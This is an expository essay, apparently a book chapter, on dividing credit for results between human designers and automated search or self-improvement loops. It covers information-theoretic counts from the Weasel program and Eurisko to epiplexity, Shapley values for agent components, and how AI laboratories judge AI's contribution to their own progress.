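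## The Weasel program and Eurisko: counting the designer's bits

Ablations and baselines measure what designers supply by its effect on a score. Another approach is to count the information designers supply, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The count is easiest for the Weasel program, which Richard Dawkins described in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how cumulative selection differs from chance.

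The Weasel program's target is the line "Methinks it is like a weasel", from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, each one of 27 possible symbols (26 letters and the space). The program starts with a random string, makes copies with occasional random errors, keeps the copy that matches the target in the most places, and repeats. In the first run Dawkins reported, it reached the target in 43 generations.

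The target phrase is one of 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40, so identifying it takes log₂(27^28), or about 133 bits. The copying errors supply none of these bits, because they are random and independent of the target. All 133 bits come from the scoring function, which contains the phrase and compares each copy with it. A score is a whole number from 0 to 28, so it carries at most log₂ 29, or 4.9 bits. Even an ideal search would therefore need at least 28 scores to be sure of identifying any phrase of this length. Most scores carry much less. A random string usually matches in zero, one or two places, so its score carries only about 1.9 bits on average.

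Dawkins therefore supplied the whole answer, and the loop extracted it a few bits at a time. He warned that the program was misleading as a model of evolution, which has no distant target. The program is also unlike most loops researchers build today. For example, a script that scores circle packings checks for overlaps and adds up the radii, but it doesn't contain a good packing.

### Active information

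Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed active information as a general measure of such help. If a blind search succeeds with probability *p* and a guided search with probability *q*, the active information is log₂(*q*/*p*).

Their first example is a lock with five wheels of ten digits. Someone with eight tries has a chance of 8 in 100,000. If a friend reveals that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the chance is 32 times higher, so the hint is worth five bits. A false hint can make *q* smaller than *p*, which makes the active information negative.

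For the Weasel phrase, Dembski and Marks analyzed a program that locks each letter once it is correct and draws new letters for the rest. The probability that it has found the phrase after *Q* tries is (1 − (26/27)^*Q*)^28, which is 52% for 100 tries. For 100 blind tries, the probability is about 10^−38, so the active information is about 126 bits.

Unlike this version, Dawkins's program did not lock letters. To lock them, the scoring function has to reveal which letters are right, which can take up to 28 bits per try instead of 4.9. With that much feedback, 26 tries are always enough. The program can submit a string of A's, then a string of B's, and so on through Z, and any position still unmatched must be a space.

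The loop does contribute through how efficiently it uses the feedback. Dembski and Marks also analyzed a search for a string of 131 binary digits that flips one digit at random and keeps the change if the score improves. If every digit is wrong at the start, the search takes about 715 tries on average, so it gains 0.18 bits per try. Testing each digit once, in order, would take 131 tries. The scoring function supplies the same answer to both searches, and whoever writes the second one deserves credit for saving 584 tries.

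### The choice of baseline

Dembski and Marks argue for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains features of living things better than unguided evolution does. They conclude that evolutionary algorithms do not create new information but use what programmers have built into them. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they then ask where a successful search gets the help it needs. *How Information Theory Is Taking Intelligent Design Mainstream* (2009), an interview with Dembski on the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, presented their earlier paper as support for intelligent design. Dembski was still applying the idea to biology in a 2026 episode, *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins*.

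The formula is only a ratio of probabilities, and using it doesn't commit anyone to that argument. Critics object that the blind baseline is arbitrary. Dembski and Marks give every string the same probability, on the principle that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we know nothing about them. They allow that other baselines are possible, but the choice changes the result. If the Weasel program could use all 95 printable keyboard characters, blind search would need 184 bits instead of 133. If blind search drew letters as often as they occur in English, it would need about 113. A language model trained on *Hamlet* could probably complete the line from its first two words, so the scoring function would have very little information left to supply.

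The choice of target matters as much. *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (Erik, 2007) describes the measure, as presented in an early draft, as taking both the search space and the target as given. If any of a million sensible sentences counted as success, blind search would need 20 bits fewer. Biology has no agreed list of the organisms that would have counted as a success, so *p* has no definite value there.

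The size of the budget has to match too. Dembski and Marks count repeated tries as a source of active information, so 1,024 random tries provide ten bits more than one try. By that standard, using more computers to run more tries counts as adding information about the problem.

For a present-day loop, the natural baseline is the base model, and the earlier results can be converted to bits against it. NVIDIA's ProRL training raised first-try accuracy on a graph-coloring task from 12% to 96%, a gain of three bits. With 2,048 tries, the base and trained models both solved everything, so the active information is zero. Sun and colleagues' model went from less than one success in 4,000 tries to solving a whole family of programming problems, a gain of about 12 bits or more. Those 12 bits measure the effect of the whole training, and the formula gives no way to divide them between the loop and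 the people who designed the reward for partial success.

### Eurisko's 146 concepts

Lenat added 146 half-page concepts by hand to Eurisko, his fleet-designing program. If half a page is 1,500 characters, and each character carries one to two bits after good compression, the concepts contain about 0.2 to 0.4 million bits.

The fleet takes far fewer bits to describe. Specifying 100 ships, with 50 parameters each and ten possible values per parameter, takes 100 × 50 × log₂ 10, or about 16,600 bits. The actual fleet would need less, because 75 of its 96 ships were the same type. Even if the other 21 were all different, the 22 designs would take only about 3,700 bits.

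Lenat therefore supplied more than ten times as many bits as it takes to write down any fleet. This rough estimate may be too high, since the two concepts that Lenat printed in full are only about 600 characters each, and at that length the total would be 90,000 to 175,000 bits. Eurisko also wrote some of the text itself, such as a note that only one of nine weapons it had examined was an energy gun. Counting the general heuristics and program code that Eurisko already had would raise the total. But no reasonable correction would bring it below the number of bits needed to write down the fleet.

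Eurisko's concepts describe the game. The comparison would be damning if they described the fleet, as the Weasel scoring function describes its phrase. One of the printed concepts contains a table of 81 numbers for how well a defense called sand works against energy guns. Much of this information came from the rulebooks, so if credit were divided by counting bits, the game's publishers would deserve a large share of Lenat's credit.

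Length is also a poor guide to relevance because it can change without affecting the result. Each row of the sand table is the row above with one added to every nonzero entry, plus a new positive entry if there is room, so a short formula could replace all 81 numbers. Eurisko would have designed the same ships with either version. Lenat could also have added thousands of pages about real navies, which would have multiplied the bits he supplied without improving the fleet.

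Counting bits would also make Lenat's morning reviews look trivial. If he held 30 reviews before the first tournament and made 20 yes-or-no decisions about rules at each, those decisions would contain at most 600 bits, less than 1% of what he had typed in. Yet he gave the reviews as his reason for claiming 60% of the credit, and a single decision to delete a bad rule could have saved days of computing.

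Many fleets might have won, so the information needed to win depends on the fraction of legal fleets that would have done so, not on the fleet's 16,600 bits. If that fraction was *w*, blind search needed log₂(1/*w*) bits, which could be far fewer than 16,600. Nobody has estimated *w*, and random sampling would be useless for estimating it if winning fleets were very rare.

### When the designers get everything

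A better count would include only the bits that help produce the result. But if we define "help" without limiting computation, the designers get nearly all the credit.

Lenat's concepts did imply a good fleet. Someone with unlimited computing could simulate every legal fleet against every other, so adding one short instruction to the concepts would be enough to specify a winner. Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea exact. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and stops. For any program *f*,

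*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*,

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. Running a program on some data cannot produce anything much more complex than the program and the data together.

Running a program longer adds little information. We can describe the state of a deterministic program after *t* steps by giving the program and the number *t*, and *t* takes roughly log₂ *t* bits to write down. A run of a trillion steps adds about 40 bits. If the program uses pseudorandom numbers, their seed adds perhaps another 64. A real run on thousands of chips also picks up some true randomness from their timing, but those random bits don't explain any skill the program gains.

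This accounting gives a strange result for AlphaZero. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that a short program can implement the training method, while the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network contains hardly more information than the rules and the training program, so the people who wrote the rules and the program would get credit for all its knowledge of openings and tactics.

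Perfect chess play would contain even less information, because a short program could search every continuation and choose the best move, although its running time would grow exponentially with the size of the board. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who proves a theorem adds almost nothing to the axioms. The measure correctly accounts for what the rules imply, but leaves out the work of finding it.

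### Information made usable by computation

Finzi and colleagues respond by limiting the time available to whoever uses the information. They consider only programs *P* that can assign a probability to any possible data within *T* steps. For data *X*, they choose the program that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The second term is the part that still looks random to that observer.

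They tested the idea on cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each on or off, changes step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so choosing one takes eight bits. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first:

| Rule | What the models learned | Random part | Epiplexity |
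|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The whole pattern, quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Almost nothing | High | Low |
| 54 | More and more, as training continued | Medium | High |

The designer supplies eight bits for each rule, and each run takes the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could go on learning. The number of bits and the amount of computing therefore don't predict how much usable structure a run will create.

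Eurisko's simulations created usable information in a similar way. Lenat's tables implied that enough armor would make a ship immune to energy guns, but nobody had worked this out. After ships with energy guns lost many simulated battles, Eurisko lowered the worth it assigned to the weapon from 500 to 100. A player with only the rulebooks would have had to repeat that work.

Even a one-bit choice by a designer can affect what a model learns. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. The order doesn't change the total information in Shannon's theory. With enough compute, however, the board-first format had higher epiplexity, probably because the models had to work out how the game reached that position. After further training, the board-first models did about as well as the others on chess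 puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead.

Epiplexity can support the claim that AlphaZero's training produced something its designers did not have, though the researchers did not measure it for AlphaZero. It can't determine what share of the credit the loop deserves, because people also wrote the training method that made the computation productive. Epiplexity also depends on the observer's time limit. In another experiment with rule 54, models given enough computing learned to work through the intermediate rows, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. The two methods of estimating epiplexity can give values that differ several-fold, although they usually rank datasets similarly. Epiplexity also counts all learnable structure, whether or not it is useful for a particular task.

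### Bits from selection and reward

The information that enters a loop while it runs is easier to bound. Choosing one of *n* outputs supplies at most log₂ *n* bits. If the Weasel program makes 100 copies per generation, each choice supplies at most 6.6 bits, so no version of it could be guaranteed to reach an arbitrary phrase in fewer than 21 generations. When Mao and colleagues picked the best of 16 training runs, that choice supplied at most four bits.

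The same calculation gives about 40 bits for AIDE², which kept seven of its 99 rewrites. That is enough to record how many rewrites it kept and which of the roughly 15 billion possible sets of seven they were. The agent that wrote the rewrites also saw earlier grades. If each grade had three decimal places, it carried at most ten bits, so all 99 carried at most 990. A page of code can contain several thousand bits. While the test results determined which text was kept, most of the text of any long rewrite must therefore have come from the earlier code and the language model.

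Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used this limit to predict how small an add-on to a model could be while still learning as much as the full model. In one experiment, the company trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with three million parameters worked as well as training all eight billion of the model's own. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts in training and so received at most 5.3 million bits.

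The true numbers are probably much lower. A reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and none if the model always fails. Rewards for repeated attempts at the same problem also contain overlapping information, because a program computes them all from the same stored answer. If each of the 10,000 answers took ten bits to write down, no number of attempts could extract more than 100,000 bits from them.

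These numbers are tiny compared with what a model learns in pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4's parameters can hold about 3 × 10^13 bits, nearly six million times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards could have supplied. Dividing credit by bits would give reinforcement learning almost none, which understates its effect, since it can turn a model that barely manages a task into one that nearly always succeeds.

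*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explicitly speculative explanation. Pretraining provides information about every next word, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, while the reward provides very little information, but all of it concerns success at the task. As evidence, the essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal for every word.

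On this view, reinforcement learning succeeds when the base model is already within a few bits of the desired behavior, and it could not teach a model language from scratch. AlphaZero had no such base and had to learn everything from its games, which is consistent with its needing millions of them. A bit of reward is therefore worth more to a model that already knows a lot, so it has no fixed value we could use to divide credit.

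### Chollet's discount for built-in knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet wanted to measure relevant information directly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any one task by building in knowledge of that task, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He distinguished tasks new to the system from tasks new to both the system and its developers. Only success on the second kind shows that the system, rather than its developers, worked out what to do.

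His formula for built-in knowledge, or priors, uses the shortest program *S* that reaches a chosen level of skill and the system *I* as it was before training. Writing *K*(*S*|*I*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *I*, he defined

priors = (*K*(*S*) − *K*(*S*|*I*)) / *K*(*S*).

The result is 0 if the initial system is no help in writing the solution and 1 if it already contains the solution. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so adding thousands of pages about real navies to Eurisko would barely change the figure. Chollet measured experience in a similar way, as the relevant new information that the system receives during training. A system's intelligence is then, roughly, its average over many tasks of

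skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

where generalization difficulty is how far the solution must go beyond what was enough in training.

The Weasel program would score zero on Chollet's formula, because it trains and is tested on the same phrase and has nothing to generalize. That seems right, but a loop that found a record circle packing would also score zero, since its search and its final test use the same problem. The formula measures how efficiently a system learns to handle new situations, not whether it can find one excellent solution. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, doubts that intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency. Chollet offered the definition as a useful guide, not as the only correct one.

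The formula's use of Kolmogorov complexity, which sets no limit on computing time, is a more serious problem for dividing credit. Given AlphaZero's untrained code and the rules of chess, a short instruction to run the training and output the result would produce a strong player, so his formula would count nearly all of AlphaZero's skill as built in. Also, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the formula can't be applied exactly to a real system.

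Chollet's practical advice avoids both problems. He recommended testing systems on tasks their developers have never seen and stating in full what knowledge the test assumes. He designed the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles on colored grids, this way. The held-out tests in most self-improvement experiments meet only part of this standard. For example, Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent on one coding benchmark and tested it on another. The test tasks were new to the loop, but both benchmarks were public and well known to researchers.

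The papers on AlphaEvolve, Absolute Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine do not report how many bits their designers supplied. Thinking Machines' figures come closest to a published count for a training loop, but they are upper limits on how many bits the rewards could convey. They leave out the choice of problems, the training code and everything in the base model.

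## Agent scaffolds: splitting credit with Shapley values

The designers' information is counted in bits and a gain in benchmark points, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Shapley values are in the same units as the benchmark score. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they earn together. A player can be anything a system could have or lack, such as a tool, an archive, a loop or a designer.

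### Averaging over orders of arrival

The invented system scores 20 with neither a loop nor an expert setup, 30 with only the loop, 35 with only the setup, and 60 with both. Adding the loop first gains 10 points, and the setup then adds 30. In the other order, the setup adds 15 and the loop adds 25. Averaging over the two orders gives the loop 17.5 points and the setup 22.5, which add up to the full gain of 40. Each share is what that component adds alone, plus half of the 15-point interaction.

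For a set *N* of *n* players, let *v*(*S*) be the value that a group *S* achieves without the others. The Shapley value of player *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The first is the fraction of all *n*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

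Shapley showed that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add the scores from two benchmarks, each player's share of the total is the sum of its shares on the two.

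In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider additivity harder to defend than efficiency or the null-player axiom. They also prove that under the four axioms, credit for a result cannot depend on other ways of reaching it. Those alternatives can still affect how we define the game. "Without the loop" could mean that nothing replaces it, or that random sampling uses its budget instead. On the uncertainty inequality, where random sampling did as well as the loop, the loop would get a large share under the first definition and nothing under the second.

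### Five components in 32 combinations

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) calculated exact Shapley values for five common parts of an agent's scaffold. Tool use lets the agent search for information, and the other four are instructions to plan, keep notes (memory), reason in a fixed format, and reflect after each step. Liu tested all 32 combinations with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several sources. The score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

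The agent scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five. The first two columns of figures below follow from Liu's scores for the individual combinations:

| Component | Gain when added to the bare agent | Loss when removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
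| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Adding planning lowered the score in 15 of the 16 possible cases. An ordinary leave-one-out ablation, which removes each component from the full agent in turn, would have made planning look harmless, because the full agent was one of the cases where planning did the least damage. Tools alone scored higher than any other combination, at 0.284, and the score fell to 0.217 when Liu added the reasoning instructions. Leave-one-out would still have favored keeping those instructions.

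On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an agent with tools, reasoning and reflection solved 43% of 100 questions, while the full agent solved 24%. Removing only planning raised the full agent's score to 42%, so leave-one-out would have shown most of that difference. Reflection's Shapley value was 0.065 on GSM8K and 0.004 on HotpotQA. The effect of reflection also depended on the base model. On HotpotQA, adding it to tools lowered the score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by the same amount with the 70-billion-parameter one.

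Liu reports that tool use accounted for 70% of the value on HotpotQA, but this figure counts negative values as if they were positive. Tool use's Shapley value of 0.177 is more than the whole gain of 0.163, because planning and memory offset some of what tools added. A Shapley value credits a player with the effect of everything the researcher has bundled into it, and here the tool instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer. Agents without those instructions often had no proper way to respond, so part of the 0.177 has little to do with searching.

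These values also come from one run of each combination. When Liu repeated 16 of the combinations ten times, the agent with everything except memory averaged 0.170, down from 0.254 in the first run, and the full agent averaged 0.177, down from 0.210. Removing memory raised the score by 0.044 in the first run but lowered the average by 0.007. The agent with only tools still scored higher than the full agent, averaging 0.233 to 0.177. Liu did not repeat the other 16 combinations, so nobody can recalculate the Shapley values from the averages.

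### Swapping modules between models

Some parts of an agent are hard to remove, because an agent that cannot act scores zero however good its other parts are. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CapaBench, which replaces parts instead. It divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, all run at first by a weak model, Llama3-8B. It then switches one or more modules to a stronger model and measures the success rate of all 16 combinations.

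With Claude 3.5 Sonnet running every module, success on mathematics problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. The action module accounted for 44.2 points of that gain and reasoning for 13.1. On command-line tasks, success rose from 1.0% to 60.8%, with reasoning accounting for 45.8 points and action for 7.1. These figures divide the credit for a better base model among the modules that used it. The human-designed workflow was the same in all 16 combinations, so it gets no credit.

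The Shapley values also depend on the choice of weak model. When Yang and colleagues repeated the robot cooperation tasks with GPT-3.5 as the default, pairs of test models kept the same ranking by reasoning value 92% of the time, but by reflection value only 58% of the time, not much better than chance.

They also built agents from the modules with the highest Shapley values. These agents beat the best single model on four of the seven kinds of task and tied on two. In mathematics, the mixed agent scored 83.8%, lower than the 86.6% Qwen2.5-32B scored alone. A module's Shapley value is an average over the particular modules it was combined with, and it may do worse with new ones.

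### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing run

The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations almost provide the four scores needed to split credit between two players, self-editing and the archive. Zhang and colleagues measured SWE-bench gains of 30 points with both, 19 with only the archive, and 3 with only self-editing.

They did not report a run with neither. If such a run would have gained *x* points, the Shapley values are

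self-editing: ½[(3 − *x*) + (30 − 19)] = 7 − *x*/2

archive: ½[(19 − *x*) + (30 − 3)] = 23 − *x*/2.

| Gain with neither (*x*) | Self-editing | Archive | Self-editing's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 23 | 23% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 21.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 2 | 18 | 10% |

Neither player gets credit for the *x* points, because the system would have gained them anyway. *x* could plausibly be around 3, because lucky scores alone could produce that. On Polyglot the gains were 24, 14 and 0. If *x* is zero, self-editing gets 5 points and the archive gets 19, which is nearly the same split.

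Noise is a bigger problem than the missing run. In Rong He's simulations, the middle 90% of outcomes spanned 28 points for both the full system and the version with a fixed editor, which implies a standard deviation of about 8.5 points for each. The standard error of the 7 points credited to self-editing is then about 6 points, so a single set of runs cannot show that self-editing deserves any credit. Reducing the error to 2 points would take nine sets, which would cost about $470,000 at $22,000 for each full run and $10,000 for each of the others.

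Even a precise answer would not divide credit between the loop and its designers, because people supplied the archive and decided to let the agents edit themselves.

### The designer as a player

Suppose the loop is one player and its designers are the other. A loop with no goal, evaluator or starting program achieves nothing, and often the designers' setup also achieves nothing until something runs it. If each alone is worth zero and together they gain *G*, whichever joins second adds all of *G*. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of *G*/2.

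The designers and the loop each get half, whether the designers worked for ten years or ten minutes and whether the loop made one obvious change or thousands of clever ones. This is why Lenat's remark that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone points to equal shares. Similarly, if three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats in a parliament, any two of them have a majority, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

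The loop's share depends on how we count the players, even when the system itself stays the same. If we list the designers' starting program, evaluator and search space as three separate players, and all are necessary, the loop's share falls from a half to a quarter. Adding the base model as another necessary player reduces it to a fifth. Someone who wanted to favor the loop could instead split it into proposing, selecting and repeating, and keep the designers as a single player, which would give the loop three quarters.

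The effect is smaller when each side achieves something alone. In the invented example, suppose we split the expert setup into a prompt and a score, neither of which helps without the other. The loop keeps the 10 points it adds alone but now gets a third of the 15-point interaction instead of half, so its share falls from 17.5 to 15. How finely we split the players affects only the division of interactions, but in most self-improvement loops the interaction with the evaluator accounts for nearly all of the gain.

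One remedy is to keep the designers' inputs together in every order, so that the loop comes either before or after all of them. The loop's share then returns to half, however many inputs we list. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of grouping to value the parts of agent skills, keeping the parts of each section together. Agent skills are files of instructions, examples and scripts, and automated loops increasingly write them. For a self-improvement loop, someone would still have to decide how to group the inputs, and the base model could reasonably go with the designers, with the loop or on its own.

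Li and colleagues also exclude orders in which a part is added before the parts it needs. A rule that tells an agent to run a script is useless if the script is missing, so removing only the script measures the damage from a broken reference as well as the script's own worth.

The same restriction seems natural for loops, since nobody can run a loop before writing its evaluator. With the designers always first, they would get credit only for what their setup achieves without the loop, and the loop would get the rest. If neither achieves anything alone, the loop's share would rise from 50% to 100%. The restriction gives up symmetry by treating two equally necessary players differently because one must come first.

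Paying people by their Shapley values would also give them bad incentives. In an example from Doron-Arad and Mossel, a creator can produce either a poor result by herself or a much better one that depends entirely on someone else's work. Her Shapley value would be the full worth of the poor result but zero for the better one, so if she wants credit she will choose the poor result. By the same logic, an engineer would lose credit by adopting somebody else's better evaluator.

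### Replacing the designer

Nobody can run a loop with no designer input, so the value of the loop alone is usually an assumption. Setting it to zero produces the 50/50 result. CapaBench suggests replacing the expert's input with a plain default, which is more informative. Researchers could run a loop and a random-sampling baseline, first with a minimal prompt and then with an expert's setup, and calculate Shapley values from the four scores. These values would divide the gain over random sampling with the minimal prompt, but would leave out the designers' work on that basic setup.

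Some experiments described earlier come close to splitting credit this way. On the uncertainty inequality, the reformulation's Shapley value is the whole improvement and the loop's is zero. In the Hyperagents experiment on grading mathematics, the transferred meta agent's Shapley value is 0.575 and the transferred task agent's is 0.055. Both agents came out of earlier loops, so the split shows which inherited part mattered more, but it doesn't measure how much the designers contributed.

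The number of combinations doubles with each new player. Five players need 32 runs, ten need 1,024, and twenty need more than a million. At $10,000 per run, testing a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine once with every combination of five designer inputs would cost $320,000.

Researchers can save money by scoring only a sample of the orders. One order of *n* players requires only *n* + 1 scores and gives an estimate for every player. Even so, Li and colleagues calculate that testing ten orders of a 50-part skill on 40 tasks, with two ways of removing each part, would take 40,800 agent runs. They cut this more than tenfold by using fewer tasks for each order and stopping once the score is close to the full skill's. They also compare each pair of scores on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty could otherwise hide the effect of a single part.

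Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns. They argue that removing one agent changes what all the later agents read and write, so the comparison is unstable and requires extra model calls. Their method uses a language model to trace which agents' statements support the final answer in a single run, then calculates Shapley values from that record. With three agents answering medical questions, it used 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every group, and its ranking of the agents broadly matched the ranking from the full calculation. The method would be hard to apply to a loop's designers, because their evaluator or search space may shape the result without contributing any statements to it.

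### Compute and algorithms since 2012

The best-known use of Shapley values for AI progress compares two contributors that both involve people. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, asked how much of the improvement since 2012 came from larger models and datasets, and how much from better algorithms. They collected test results for more than 200 models and fitted an equation of the form

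*L* = (*A*/*N*^α) e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B*/*D*^β) e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)).

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* its number of parameters, *D* the size of its training data, and *Y* its year of publication. The two exponential factors represent yearly improvements in how well algorithms use parameters and data. This gives four players, and the equation predicts a score for every combination, including models that nobody has trained, such as one of GPT-3's size with the algorithms of 2012.

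Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the gains to scale and 5–40% to algorithms. The range is wide partly because the split depends on the starting point. For the progress up to GPT-3, algorithms get 19% of the credit if the starting point is a 2012 recurrent network, 11% if it is a 2016 LSTM, and 7% if it is a 2018 transformer.

The split also depends on the units. The Shapley calculation divides the fall in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word. By another of the paper's estimates, better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that gives algorithms 42% of the credit. In an earlier study of image recognition, two of the same researchers, Erdil and Besiroglu, credited algorithms with 25–70%.

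The equation avoids expensive reruns by relying on assumptions, and later work has questioned an important one, that a year of algorithmic progress saves the same fraction of resources at every scale. Gundlach and Fogelson (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested some innovations and surveyed others, and could account for less than a 100-fold saving at small scales. Most of the remaining progress seems to come from changes that save more as compute grows, notably the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Compute and algorithms therefore interact more strongly than the equation allows. Shapley values could still divide the gain, but they would have to be calculated from scores that reflect this interaction. Ho and colleagues had themselves warned that an innovation's benefits might depend on scale, and that the effects of algorithms and compute were hard to separate because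 the two had improved together.

### Loop against designer in published work

No published study appears to have calculated Shapley values with a self-improvement loop and its designers as the players. The closest is probably the study by Li and colleagues, which calculates Shapley values for parts of skills, because automated loops often write such skills. But its players are parts of the finished product. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) reports Shapley values for models of different sizes, with and without a memory that lets them refine their strategies. The memory lowered the largest model's value and generally raised the smaller models' values. These results show how self-refinement shifts credit between models, but the refinement loop has no Shapley value of its own because it is not a player.

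Other recent papers use simpler methods to divide credit. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) removes one part of a planning agent at a time. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) tests each section of an automatically optimized prompt by adding it alone and by removing it from the full prompt. One of the four sections accounted for nearly all the value, and summing the gains from single sections would have greatly overstated the gain from the full prompt.

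When one of the contributors is a human expert, people still usually divide credit by judgement. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes scientific software that an AI agent mostly wrote under a physicist's supervision. The physicist spent much less time than the agent but made three decisive corrections. The paper argues that credit should reflect "irreplaceability, not volume", because any capable coding agent could have done the routine repairs.

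Shapley values can express that argument, but only if we add a player who did no work. If the physicist and one agent are both necessary, each gets half the credit. If we add a second agent that could have replaced the first, the physicist gets two thirds and each agent gets a sixth. The physicist's share rises because the first agent was replaceable, and the unused agent gets as much credit as the one that wrote the code.

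## AI laboratories: how much of their progress they credit to AI

Nobody can measure all four combinations that a two-player Shapley value needs when the players are a company's research staff and the AI models that help them. A laboratory can't repeat a year without its models, or without its people. Even a temporary withdrawal would be hard to interpret, because organizations adapt. In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on work involving its new Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the next week, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A laboratory that switched off its coding agents for a month would probably shift its effort similarly. The lost output would then reflect how easily the laboratory could replace the agents rather than how much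 they normally contribute.

Laboratories and outside groups therefore use indirect measures. They compare recent progress with the earlier trend, count how much of the work AI does, or test whether AI can match a human discovery it has not seen.

### Comparing progress with its trend

If AI is speeding up AI research, models should be improving faster than they used to. Google DeepMind looked for such a change and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon itself scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

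DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit in an interview published on November 29. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities.

These statements do not contradict each other, because the October finding was about acceleration and Kavukcuoglu was talking about contribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index used to rise by 10 points a year, all due to people. The easy improvements then run out, so people add only 7 points a year and AI adds 3. The index still rises by 10 points a year, with no acceleration, although AI now accounts for 30% of the progress. A steady trend shows only that AI's contribution was not large enough to raise the yearly total.

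Kavukcuoglu also seems to have used the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly. The News International describes it as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. That fits Google's second finding in October, that AI was automating some parts of the research while humans remained involved.

His statement also covered a later period. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, three of them after the October report. AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, but the releases are weak evidence of that. A company can develop several versions of a model at the same time, so four releases in five weeks need not mean four rounds of improvement.

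The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on Argon. Google attributed Argon's high score to compute and organization, while Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for a series of releases that began with Argon. Both could have mattered, but Google's October explanation deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up, because Google had an index to compare it with.

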